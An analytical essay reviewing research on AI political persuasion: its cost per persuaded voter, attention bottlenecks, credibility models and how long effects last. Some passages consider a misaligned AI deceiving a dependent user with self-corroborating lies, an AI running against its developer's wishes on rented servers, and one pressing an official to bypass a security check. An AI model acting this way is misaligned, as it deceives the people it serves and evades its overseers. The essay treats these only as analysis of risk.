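In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of persuasion, including the cost of finding listeners. They follow the political scientist John Zaller, who treated receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps.

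The researchers measured acceptance in surveys. In the first, more than 5,100 people either watched an unrelated video, discussed immigration with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should qualify for lower tuition fees. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for the policy by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second survey, which covered three issues and included 5,267 people, the chatbot also showed no advantage over real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

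The researchers then bought ads on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, inviting people to chat with an AI. Spending $199.74 on these ads produced 55 conversations. A second campaign offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 102 wrote the chatbot at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

A feature in *Science* described this result in August 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature, reports that 73 people out of 8,000 were willing to talk politics with an AI. That is slightly misleading, because most of the others presumably scrolled past the ad as they would any ad. The figure measures how hard it is to get attention, and may be weak evidence of how people feel about discussing politics with a machine.

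Chen and colleagues combined these costs with the 5-point lasting effect to estimate what it costs to gain one supporter.

| Method | Cost of each contact | Cost per persuaded voter | Persuaded voters available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 per view | $100 | 21,000 from a month's campaign |
| Meta ad, unpaid chat | $3.68 per conversation | $74 | no estimate |
| Meta ad, chat paid $1 | $2.64 per conversation | $53 | 57,000 if 130 million adults saw the ad |
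| Paid survey panel | $2.39 per conversation | $48 | 5,500 if every US member took part |

The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75 for the AI, according to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). The $53 figure also counts people who wrote a single message and left. Counting only those who wrote at least two would raise it to about $73.

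The assumptions behind this comparison heavily favour the AI. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's measured effect would survive in real life, where nobody tells viewers to pay careful attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the 1%, arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overrate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive.

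With the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If real conversations worked only half as well as those in the survey, the AI's cost would double, to between $96 and $150. Some drop seems likely, since Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found the survey participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. So the claim that AI persuasion costs half to three-quarters as much as ordinary campaigning is weak, and AI persuasion may well cost several times more.

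Even under these assumptions, which favor the chatbot, Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods are easier to scale. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign can show an unskippable ad to 42 million people, whereas a chatbot needs people who agree to talk to it. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the Meta ad would have to reach about half of all American adults to produce 1.1 million conversations in which the user sends at least two messages.

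Per person reached, though, their own figures put the two methods nearly level, with an average lasting shift of 0.05 points for the YouTube ad and 0.04 for the Meta invitation. The ads' advantage therefore depends a good deal on how much of their measured effect one assumes they keep. If they kept 14%, they would achieve about 16 times as much per person reached as the invitation to chat.

### More skill or more listeners

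Stronger persuaders have appeared since that study. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by about 13.9 points immediately after a conversation. If 73 in 8,253 people engage, as with the paid Meta ad, the average shift across everyone approached is

0.0088 × 13.9 ≈ 0.12 points.

This estimate is probably generous, because a typical conversation in that experiment lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, far more than writing two messages. Even a perfect persuader who moved all 73 of those people from 0 to 100 would shift the average by less than 0.9 points.

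So few people engage that a small difference in how many do cancels a large difference in skill. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points in conversation, but a debater who got 14 or 15 people in every thousand to talk would have as much influence as an AI that got nine. The debater would struggle to hold all those conversations, while the AI could answer every reply at once, but that advantage only matters once many people have replied.

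*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more impact than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Tappin, who also worked on the experiments by Hackenburg's team, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average ones.

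In the contest between humans and AI, the widest gap, between ordinary online workers and the AI, was less than threefold. Better models don't change this much. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with campaign ads using newer models and found that the AI is now more persuasive than the ads when people have to pay attention. On tuition for undocumented students, the models raised support by 20.3 points and an ad by 13.5. The older chatbot had raised it by about 13. If the same fraction of the effect lasted, this improvement would cut the estimated cost per persuaded voter to between about $30 and $50. That is useful to a campaign, but a gain of half is small next to hundredfold differences in exposure.

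A system that persuades better than any human would probably also be somewhat better at winning attention, since that is itself a kind of persuasion. If its headlines raised the share of people who engage from 1% to 3%, its influence would triple. But the AI's lead over human experts seems to come largely from supplying many relevant facts quickly, and an ad seen for two seconds has no room for them. Nobody has shown a comparable lead in getting strangers to stop scrolling.

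The AI could also send out finished messages instead of holding conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation shifted people's views only about 50% more than a static message did, so messages would have a larger total effect if they reached more than about one and a half times as many people. Getting a stranger to read a paragraph is surely easier than getting them to discuss it for ten minutes, but conversation is where AI has its clearest lead over people.

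One difficulty with static messages is that everyone else can now produce them easily too. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them. They argue that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect AI to have larger effects on production, where it helps groups that previously lacked the staff to make much content. If they are right, the supply of messages will grow much faster than the time people spend reading them, and the average message will get less attention.

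The same bottleneck may apply to getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, and its results suggest that the choice of persuasive technique matters less for behaviour than for attitudes. It identifies exposure or engagement as the likely main obstacle. People who already sympathise with a cause but haven't acted may be the exception, since they are presumably easier to draw into a conversation.

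So far, there is little evidence that AI persuasion has large effects outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion technology, so its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. The UK AI Security Institute also reports little evidence that anyone is using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale. These findings are consistent with the arithmetic but can't confirm it, because an average shift of 0.12 points would be far too small for an opinion poll to detect, even if it tipped a close election.

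### People who come to the AI

Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the experiments show real persuasive ability and that AI has made persuasion cheap. But Simon calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the persuader is a swindler or a public health agency.

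The argument works well against a persuader that has to find listeners, but much less well against an assistant that people open themselves. Chen and colleagues put the daily users of six leading assistants at about 121 million in March 2025. By early 2026, about 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (in *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*). If one in a hundred of them raised a political question in a given week, that would make nine million conversations. Paid advertising to half of America's adults would produce about an eighth as many.

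The engagement rate of 0.9% does not apply to such a system. According to Huxiu, the *Science* feature made the same point, noting that many people already seek out AI to talk things over.

An assistant's chance to persuade depends on how often the conversation gives it an opening. A user who asks which party has the better plan for hospitals is already paying attention and has raised the topic. A request for a recipe doesn't bring up politics, but the psychologist Jacob Teeny thinks a chatbot could still steer the conversation there. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he imagines one that answers a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

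An aside like that would reach an enormous number of people but would probably move each of them very little. The large effects in the experiments came from long, fact-filled conversations about one issue, and someone in the middle of cooking won't sit through one. To persuade people that way, the assistant would have to keep returning to a subject the user hadn't raised, which many users would find odd or irritating.

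An AI has a better chance to persuade when users ask it for advice, because they want an answer and may act on it. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books, and 68% of people chose the one it favoured. If people would otherwise have split evenly, the AI changed the choice of about 18 in 100. Choosing the wrong book does little harm, so the figure may be much lower for choosing a surgeon or leaving a job. On the other hand, people often know less about surgeons than about books, and have more reason to ask for advice.

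*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes this reasoning furthest. It describes an AI that people rely on for nearly everything, so its lies look just like the thousand true answers it has already given. In the essay's example, the AI lies that a trusted adviser is secretly working against the user. When the user checks, six other sources agree, but all of them trace back to the same AI. The essay argues that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, though it could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

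This scenario completely answers Simon's objection about attention, since the AI already has the attention of the person it is trying to influence. A minister who would never click on an ad for a chatbot may well ask one to summarise the morning's papers. But the scenario assumes far more than a large user base. The AI must also supply most of the information users would check its answers against, which isn't yet true for people with colleagues, newspapers and a telephone. The adviser in the example can also deny the accusation.

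### Whose audience is it?

An assistant's audience is a stock in Dierickx and Cool's sense, and the company that runs the assistant built most of it. The company can also change the model without changing the app people use. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, the old model would lose its audience to the new one.

AI companies treat their users as an audience to sell to advertisers, as newspapers do. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #152* reported that in January 2026 OpenAI was planning to put ads in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT. Other people want to reach this audience without paying. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly write to get a place in AI systems' answers, just as they have long written to rank well in search results.

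Outsiders have trouble taking over the audience because, as Olson points out, they can't simply alter ChatGPT. They can adapt an underlying model and put it on a website as a customer service bot, or use it to text people. Olson thinks a campaign could do this within weeks for about $50,000 in computing costs. But it would reach only the website's visitors and the people who answer its texts, so it would still need to find an audience. Chen, Kalla and Le worry more about malicious actors gaining control of the systems people already consult for political information, because those actors would get the audience along with the model. Nyhan and colleagues see a similar danger in governments that control AI development and could build their preferred version of events into the technology.

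A model that a company uses to talk to its customers can influence them without having an audience of its own, for as long as the company keeps it in service. In some ways, the company can monitor the model more easily than a human employee, since it may keep records of what the model writes and can test it with invented customers. A crude campaign across millions of conversations would leave a great deal of evidence. A slight slant would be harder to detect, and might be enough to have the intended effect across an audience that large.

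An AI without a sponsor has none of this. It might be a copy running on rented computers, or a system acting against its developer's wishes. It starts with no users, and the usual ways of getting them require an account, a means of payment and often proof of identity, which large platforms commonly demand from political advertisers. Even the small Meta experiment needed about $464 for ads and gift cards, an advertising account and a university sponsor named on the invitation. Chen and colleagues note that university sponsors tend to get higher response rates than others, so an anonymous advertiser might well attract fewer than nine people in a thousand. Fake accounts might get around the identity checks, but they work by imitating someone else's standing.

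Such an AI could still write to many people and wait for replies. Each conversation in the Meta experiment cost only about five cents in computing, so the AI could afford a low response rate. If each person has a 0.9% chance of engaging, and their decisions are independent, an AI that approaches a hundred people has about a 59% chance that at least one will talk to it. Those are decent odds if the AI needs any willing person, for instance to rent it a server. If it needs a particular official, the chance is still 0.9%, and probably lower if a secretary screens the official's messages.

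## Being believed without a track record

Suppose the official does reply to the AI's message. She then has to decide how much of it to believe without any record of the sender's past statements. Economists have studied this problem for decades with models in which a "sender" knows something that a "receiver" wants to know. The models set fairly exact limits on what a stranger's word can achieve, provided the receiver reasons as carefully as they assume. Real people seem to be much less careful, at least when little depends on the answer.

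### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed what economists now call cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it before acting. It showed that the sender will report only the range his information falls in, not exactly what he knows. Talk becomes more informative as the two parties' interests get closer.

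Suppose a mechanic knows how badly a car is damaged on a scale from 0 to 100, and the owner thinks every value equally likely. The owner wants to spend in proportion to the true damage, while the mechanic wants her to spend 10 points more than that. She can't rely on an exact figure, because she knows he would inflate it. But he can credibly say "minor" (below 30) or "serious" (above 30). The owner then spends 15 or 65, the middle of each range. At a damage of exactly 30, the mechanic would like her to spend 40, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie on either side of 30. If he wanted her to spend 25 points too much, he would always say "serious" and she would learn nothing.

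The same thing happens whenever the receiver knows that the sender wants one particular action regardless of the truth. If someone would urge the official to sign in every case, she learns nothing from that advice. If she knew that an AI's aims were opposed to hers, and reasoned like the receiver in the model, she would ignore its advice however well it argued.

### How much a credible sender can gain

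In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a sender can gain by committing in advance to a way of gathering and reporting information. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction every time, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must by law report its full result. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely.

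Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100, and with a perfect one she convicts 30. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

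He can't do better than 60, because a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence have to average out to what she believed before. If she acts only when her belief reaches some threshold, the threshold multiplied by the chance that she acts cannot exceed her prior belief. So

chance of action ≤ prior belief ÷ threshold.

In the example, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. For a more serious decision, where the judge wants to be 90% sure, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. Complete honesty would produce 30 convictions in either case, so choosing the evidence cleverly gains the prosecutor 30 convictions at the lower threshold and only three at the higher one.

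Odd requests succeed much less often because the prior is so low. If the official thinks a request to bypass a security check has a 1% chance of being legitimate, and she needs to be 90% sure, she will comply at most about 1.1% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can gain a sender more than this kind of commitment. Their limit would therefore apply to a superhuman persuader too, as long as the listener reasons correctly and the persuader can't change what she wants.

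### Where credibility comes from

The prosecutor is credible because the law obliges him to report what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention contracts, public registers of drug trials and reputation as sources of credibility. An unknown AI usually has none of these, and a variation on the judge's case shows how much persuasive power it loses as a result.

*Persuasion via weak institutions* models a reader who can't tell whether a report is genuine or was dictated by a leader. Suppose the prosecutor secretly rigs some share of his reports to say "guilty". Even if the genuine investigations never made a mistake, rigging 43% of the reports would produce 30 false "guilty" results alongside the 30 true ones. If he rigged any more, the judge would stop convicting anybody. At the 90% threshold, she would stop once he rigged about 5%.

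For the less serious decision, the judge can rely on a source she thinks has a 57% chance of being genuine, but for the grave one she needs about 95%. Just below those levels, the sender has no influence at all. People normally get that kind of assurance from a track record, which suggests that a newcomer could do quite well on small matters but fail completely on large ones.

Even a reputation is an imperfect substitute for a binding commitment. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a sender who tells the truth today only so that new listeners will believe him tomorrow. However patient he is, he does as well as a sender with a binding commitment only if listeners can monitor his past accuracy perfectly and his best strategy never involves sending different messages in identical cases. The prosecutor's strategy fails the second condition, since some innocent defendants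 get an incriminating result and others don't.

The version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Persuasion for the long run*, adds a more encouraging result for newcomers. If the public record shows only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings do, a sender can get the full benefit of commitment without any added loss. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) likewise finds that reputation can support some of Kamenica and Gentzkow's results when lying slightly reduces the sender's payoff. An AI might therefore rely on a published accuracy score instead of personal acquaintances. But a score also has to be built up over time, and a new system starts without one.

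A newcomer can sometimes avoid the problem by offering evidence that the listener can check. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of a public taste test and a free software trial. An AI that supplies working code or a proof doesn't need anyone to trust it, because the recipient can run the code or have the proof checked. In these cases, evidence fully replaces reputation. But the recipient can't check a promise about next year or the sender's stated motives in this way, and the official probably most wants to know about those before dealing with a stranger.

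### Do people reason like the judge?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than most accounts suggest. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he calls the way people evaluate claims "open vigilance". They compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and means well. If none of this gives them a reason to accept a claim, they mostly keep their existing beliefs. On this view, a stranger with no track record should rarely change anyone's mind about anything important.

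The persuasion experiments fit this rather badly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, an unknown partner won over almost half of a policy's opponents, and people's sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims a persuader made predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims.

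Outright manipulation seems to go unnoticed too. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people detected few of the manipulative turns in a conversation, though they complied less after a well-timed warning.

Mercier's account can explain some of this. People can only compare a claim with what they already know, and few know many statistics about public policy. They resisted better when they had knowledge or settled views, as in the trivia quiz and the American election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of objections.

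The stakes were also very low, so the threshold for moving a slider must be far below 90%. An unverified figure from a stranger may be enough to justify moving a slider ten points but nowhere near enough to justify signing a contract. The experiments therefore don't show that people would be as trusting if they had something to lose, and the judge's example suggests they could be far less trusting.

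So vigilance seems to work better as a test of plausibility than of honesty. It helps people reject claims that clash with what they know, but does little to stop them from believing a stranger about things they don't know. An AI could still get an official to believe a lot, because she has never looked up many of the facts behind her decisions herself.

### Labels and warnings

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more guarded when they know a message came from a machine. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. About nine in ten of those who saw a label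 believed it.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, which could also be chance. Only older people seemed to mind the AI label. Their support rose about 3 points less with it than with the human label. A small penalty might have gone undetected, but a label evidently doesn't come close to cancelling the messages' effect.

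This experiment was a fairly mild test of distrust, though. The label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which is a credential as much as a warning. The researchers had also picked topics on which few people hold firm views, and had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made people rate content as less accurate but had limited effects beyond that, so people may say they trust a machine less and still let it influence them about as much.

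Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards that differed only in whether they explained the chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices. The explanation reduced persuasion, with estimated reductions on all 60 policy issues. People who saw it argued back more in their own minds. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder and the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They didn't leave the conversation sooner, so the drop in persuasion came from how they responded to the arguments.

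The cheap-talk model predicts this result. In the model, what the sender wants matters far more than what kind of thing the sender is, so a disclosure of purpose should affect listeners more than a label does. The result also suggests that strangers get much of their credibility from listeners who haven't thought about the strangers' motives. An AI with something to hide will not volunteer its purpose, so this defence depends on a platform or employer disclosing it, or on a law requiring disclosure.

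A more general warning may help even when nobody knows a particular chatbot's aims. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice telling people that developers and users can instruct a language model to persuade, and that the model may then give biased or selective information. In the second study, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. Inoculation, as psychologists use the term, combines a warning with practice at refuting a weakened version of the argument or trick. People in these studies got only the warning, so full inoculation might protect them better.

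Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, told Science News that people in her research who were more familiar with how AI models work were less susceptible to their persuasion. She said that knowing a bot makes mistakes may protect them. But people who understand AI may also differ in other ways, such as in how much they know about politics. Fisher also suspects that people see humans as more fallible than machines. If so, an unknown AI may begin with slightly more credibility than an unknown person because other machines have a good record.

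But warnings don't always work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for books with a chatbot that promoted some of them. One group was explicitly warned about this and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book throughout. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, since a label on a book doesn't show which of the chatbot's sentences are sales talk. Most people kept their book when offered cash instead. Learning afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them lowered that share by only about 5 percentage points.

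Perhaps the shoppers were right not to care. A promoted book can still be good, and someone who likes it has little reason to return it. The shoppers' interests were close enough to the seller's for the talk to be of some use, which would not be the case if the seller were asking for a password.

### What a friend's text is worth

If people believe strangers this easily, a relationship might not add much. Research on voter turnout offers a rare chance to measure how much it adds, because researchers have tested similar short text messages from friends and from organisations the recipients had no connection with.

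Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied an app called Outvote before the 2018 American midterm elections. Users chose which phone contacts to remind to vote, and the app took them through the list, offering a ready-made message for each person. It skipped each contact with a probability of 5%, which created a random control group without disturbing the users much. Public voting records showed who had voted. Among people who received a text because the app hadn't skipped them, the text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 15.3.

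The friends' eloquence can't explain this, because about 98% of the messages used the default wording or something very close to it. The most common message just gave the date and a link for finding a polling place.

In the same election, the non-profit Vote.org and researchers tested mass texts in a national experiment covering about 7.1 million people. Turnout rose by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. VoteAmerica's *2018*, the organiser's summary of what appears to be the same programme, gives an almost identical 0.26 points and notes that the recipients had no prior relationship with the sender.

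Averaged over everyone meant to receive a text, whether or not it reached them, the effect was 2.1 points for texts from friends and 0.25 points for mass texts, or about eight times as large for friends. The 8.3-point figure for friends covers only people for whom the app's random choice decided whether they got a text. Comparing it with the 0.25 points therefore doesn't show that a text from a friend is worth 33 from strangers.

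But that average understates the effect of a friend's text on someone who receives it. Many users made long lists and gave up partway through, so most of the people on them never heard from their friend. Mass-texting systems often reach more than 90% of their targets, so adjusting for texts that never arrived would raise the mass-texting figure only from 0.25 to about 0.28.

Other differences also affect the comparison:

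- Outvote's users chose whom to contact, and presumably chose people they thought would welcome it. An organisation working from a database can't do that.
- Schein and colleagues kept only people whom two separate databases had matched to the same voter. VoteAmerica's figure rises to 0.42 points without the weakest phone matches and the texts that only encouraged early voting.
- The mass programme was aimed at people of colour and unmarried women, many of whom were not especially likely to vote. In the Outvote study, 76% of even the control group voted.
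- Mass texts seem to work better in some places than others. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket*, pooled four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters and found an average effect of 0.74 points.

The 2.1-point average for friends' texts is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 3.9 points. At the bottom of that range, they would be hardly more effective than the American mass texts and less effective than the Danish ones. A friend's text probably has several times the effect of an organisation's, but the exact ratio is very uncertain.

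VoteAmerica's experiments also give a rough idea of what better wording can do. One version of the texts thanked people for being registered and reminded them that whether they vote is public record. It raised turnout by 0.50 points, compared with 0.11 for the standard message, so better wording added about 0.4 points to the effect of a stranger's text. Sending an ordinary message from a friend instead of an organisation added about 1.8 points. The estimates are very uncertain and the recipients were very different, so this comparison only suggests that the relationship matters more than the wording.

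Turnout is an imperfect measure of belief, however. Few people who got these texts doubted that the election was on 6 November, and most already thought voting was good. Schein and colleagues mention social pressure as one possible explanation for the effect, since people may not want to disappoint a friend who is counting on them. If that is the main reason, the friend was using goodwill more than credibility, and an AI would need more than convincing arguments to reproduce it.

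### Trust in people one has never met

Online creators are an intermediate case, because their followers trust them without knowing them. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged people to follow five progressive-minded creators. For some, these creators mostly covered politics. For others, they mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally discussed a policy issue. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics.

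The encouragement varied too. Some people received only recommendations, some got a dollar for each creator they followed, and others could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. The quizzes worked by far the best, and people in that group watched 11 to 15 videos per creator.

Following either set of progressive creators moved people's policy views to the left. Around election time, their views differed from the comparison group's by about a tenth of a standard deviation, partly because the comparison group had moved to the right. This gap is small but larger than typical campaign outreach achieves. When participants later chose between causes to donate to, those who had followed the progressive creators favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by around 10 points more than the control groups did. Their turnout didn't rise, so people can evidently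 believe a creator without acting on the creator's behalf.

People rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy than the others. These creators shifted policy views about as much as the political ones while posting far fewer political videos, so each of their political videos probably shifted views much more. One possible reason is that someone who usually talks about cooking doesn't seem to have a political motive. The persuasive effects were also largest among people who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. Chmel and colleagues conclude that within several months, followers had formed parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided feelings of closeness to and trust in a media figure.

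Another group received no videos, only emails and text messages every two weeks summarising the policy messages that the mostly apolitical creators covered. The creators generally had larger effects than these summaries. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to separating the message from the messenger, and it suggests that the messenger adds to the effect.

It is hard to tell how much of that is due to trust. The quiz group watched dozens of videos and had money at stake, while a text message takes seconds to read or ignore. Video may also hold attention better than text. People who already half agreed with a creator may also have found that creator both more likeable and more convincing, which could explain some of the link between trust and persuasion. The experiment shows that creators without formal authority can win trust and influence people's views, but not how much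 influence they would have had without the trust.

### Contests that nobody has run

None of these experiments has compared an AI with someone the listener already trusted, such as a colleague of ten years. Every persuader Hackenburg and colleagues tested, human or AI, was a stranger. They point out that much persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and patients, and that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust.

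The AI's lead of four to eight points was therefore measured in a contest where neither side had a reputation. A debater with no track record has to win by argument, and the AI can supply arguments faster. A family doctor who says "I wouldn't take that drug if I were you" may offer no argument, and the patient may still be right to listen, because the doctor has given sound advice before and could lose a licence for giving bad advice.

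The AI might still persuade the patient. Patients don't always follow their doctors' advice, and a doctor has perhaps ten minutes per patient, while an AI can answer questions all evening. When the patient has no strong feelings and little to lose, 37 claims might well outweigh a familiar doctor's brief opinion. The judge's arithmetic suggests that the doctor's advantage would grow with the stakes, because a patient deciding about surgery needs to be much surer of the source than one choosing toothpaste.

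A fair test would therefore have to vary the stakes as well as the persuader, and let people talk to someone else before deciding, as they usually do when a decision matters. If the official asks her colleague about the AI's proposal, he may only need to ask who sent it and what they want, rather than rebut all 37 claims. The disclosure experiment suggests that knowing what a persuader wants is enough to make people more resistant.

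## Whether repeated contact builds lasting trust faster

A family doctor or a colleague of ten years has a history with the listener, which an AI lacks on first contact but might acquire. If it could do so in weeks, it would soon have social capital of its own and would not need a substitute. Dierickx and Cool expected stocks built quickly to end up smaller than those built slowly. But we should first ask whether conversations with an AI build any lasting stock of trust at all.

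### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to their human and AI persuaders. Of those who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again five to ten months after the conversation, typically ten. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

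Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, so a fundraiser who wanted another gift would apparently have had to ask again.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they reused their registered methods, and people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. They point out that if participants had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, no effect should have remained months later. There is no sign that AI persuasion fades faster, which the researchers had thought possible because the AI's long, rapid messages might produce shallower agreement. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, though the human figure is too imprecise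 to show that AI persuasion lasts longer.

Most of the effect seems to fade within weeks, with a small remainder lasting longer. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A similar share of the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot, about 5 points of 13, remained after five weeks. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, far less than the 1.9 that remained. These experiments used different models and issues, so they don't form a single curve.

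Some changes in belief last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people explain a conspiracy theory they believed to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence that addressed their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. The researchers corrected their data in September 2026, and both findings appear in the summary published with the corrected data. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracies that hadn't been discussed. In the Massachusetts ballot experiment, by contrast, a change of mind about psychedelics didn't carry over to cannabis.

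*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an even more durable effect, though over a shorter period. Among 400 people, a conversation with an AI raised scores for intellectual humility, and the gain was just as large 14 days later. Perhaps changes in policy opinions fade faster because parties, newspapers and friends keep arguing for people's old views, while few people hear regular arguments against being humble. Nobody seems to have tested this.

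A lasting change of belief is also not the same as lasting trust in whoever caused it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the conspiracy conversations work, using two experiments with 2,193 people that removed one feature at a time. The effect survived when people were told that the AI would try to change their minds, when the conversation was presented as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. A single tailored message also worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments reduced the effect substantially. Larger changes of belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport.

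The listener therefore probably retains a fact, or a doubt about an old belief, and can do so without remembering who supplied it. That suits a persuader who wants to change one particular belief, but it helps little when the persuader next wants something else.

### Whether conversations add up

Decay matters less when people talk to an AI regularly, because each conversation can renew the effects of the last. How much this helps depends on whether the effects accumulate.

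Suppose each conversation moves someone by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. If effects add up, the level after each conversation is *r* times the previous level, plus *e*. The level stops rising when the loss between conversations equals the gain from each one, which happens at

*e* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If effects don't add up, each conversation only restores the level to *e*.

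Suppose *e* is 12.9 and *r* is 0.4, roughly the share of the effect that survived a month in the 2025 experiments. If the effects of monthly conversations add up, the level would be 12.9 points after the first, 18.1 after the second and 20.1 after the third, and would gradually approach 21.5. If they don't add up, each conversation would return the level to 12.9. Eventually, the level just before each conversation would be about 8.6 points if the effects add up and 5.2 if they don't. The value of *r* is only illustrative, since it comes from an older model and would be different for weekly or daily conversations.

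Even if the effects of repeated conversations didn't add up, monthly contact would keep opinions further from where they started than the 1.9 points that remain after a single conversation. A persuader with regular access has a large advantage over one that talks to someone only once, but it has to keep that access.

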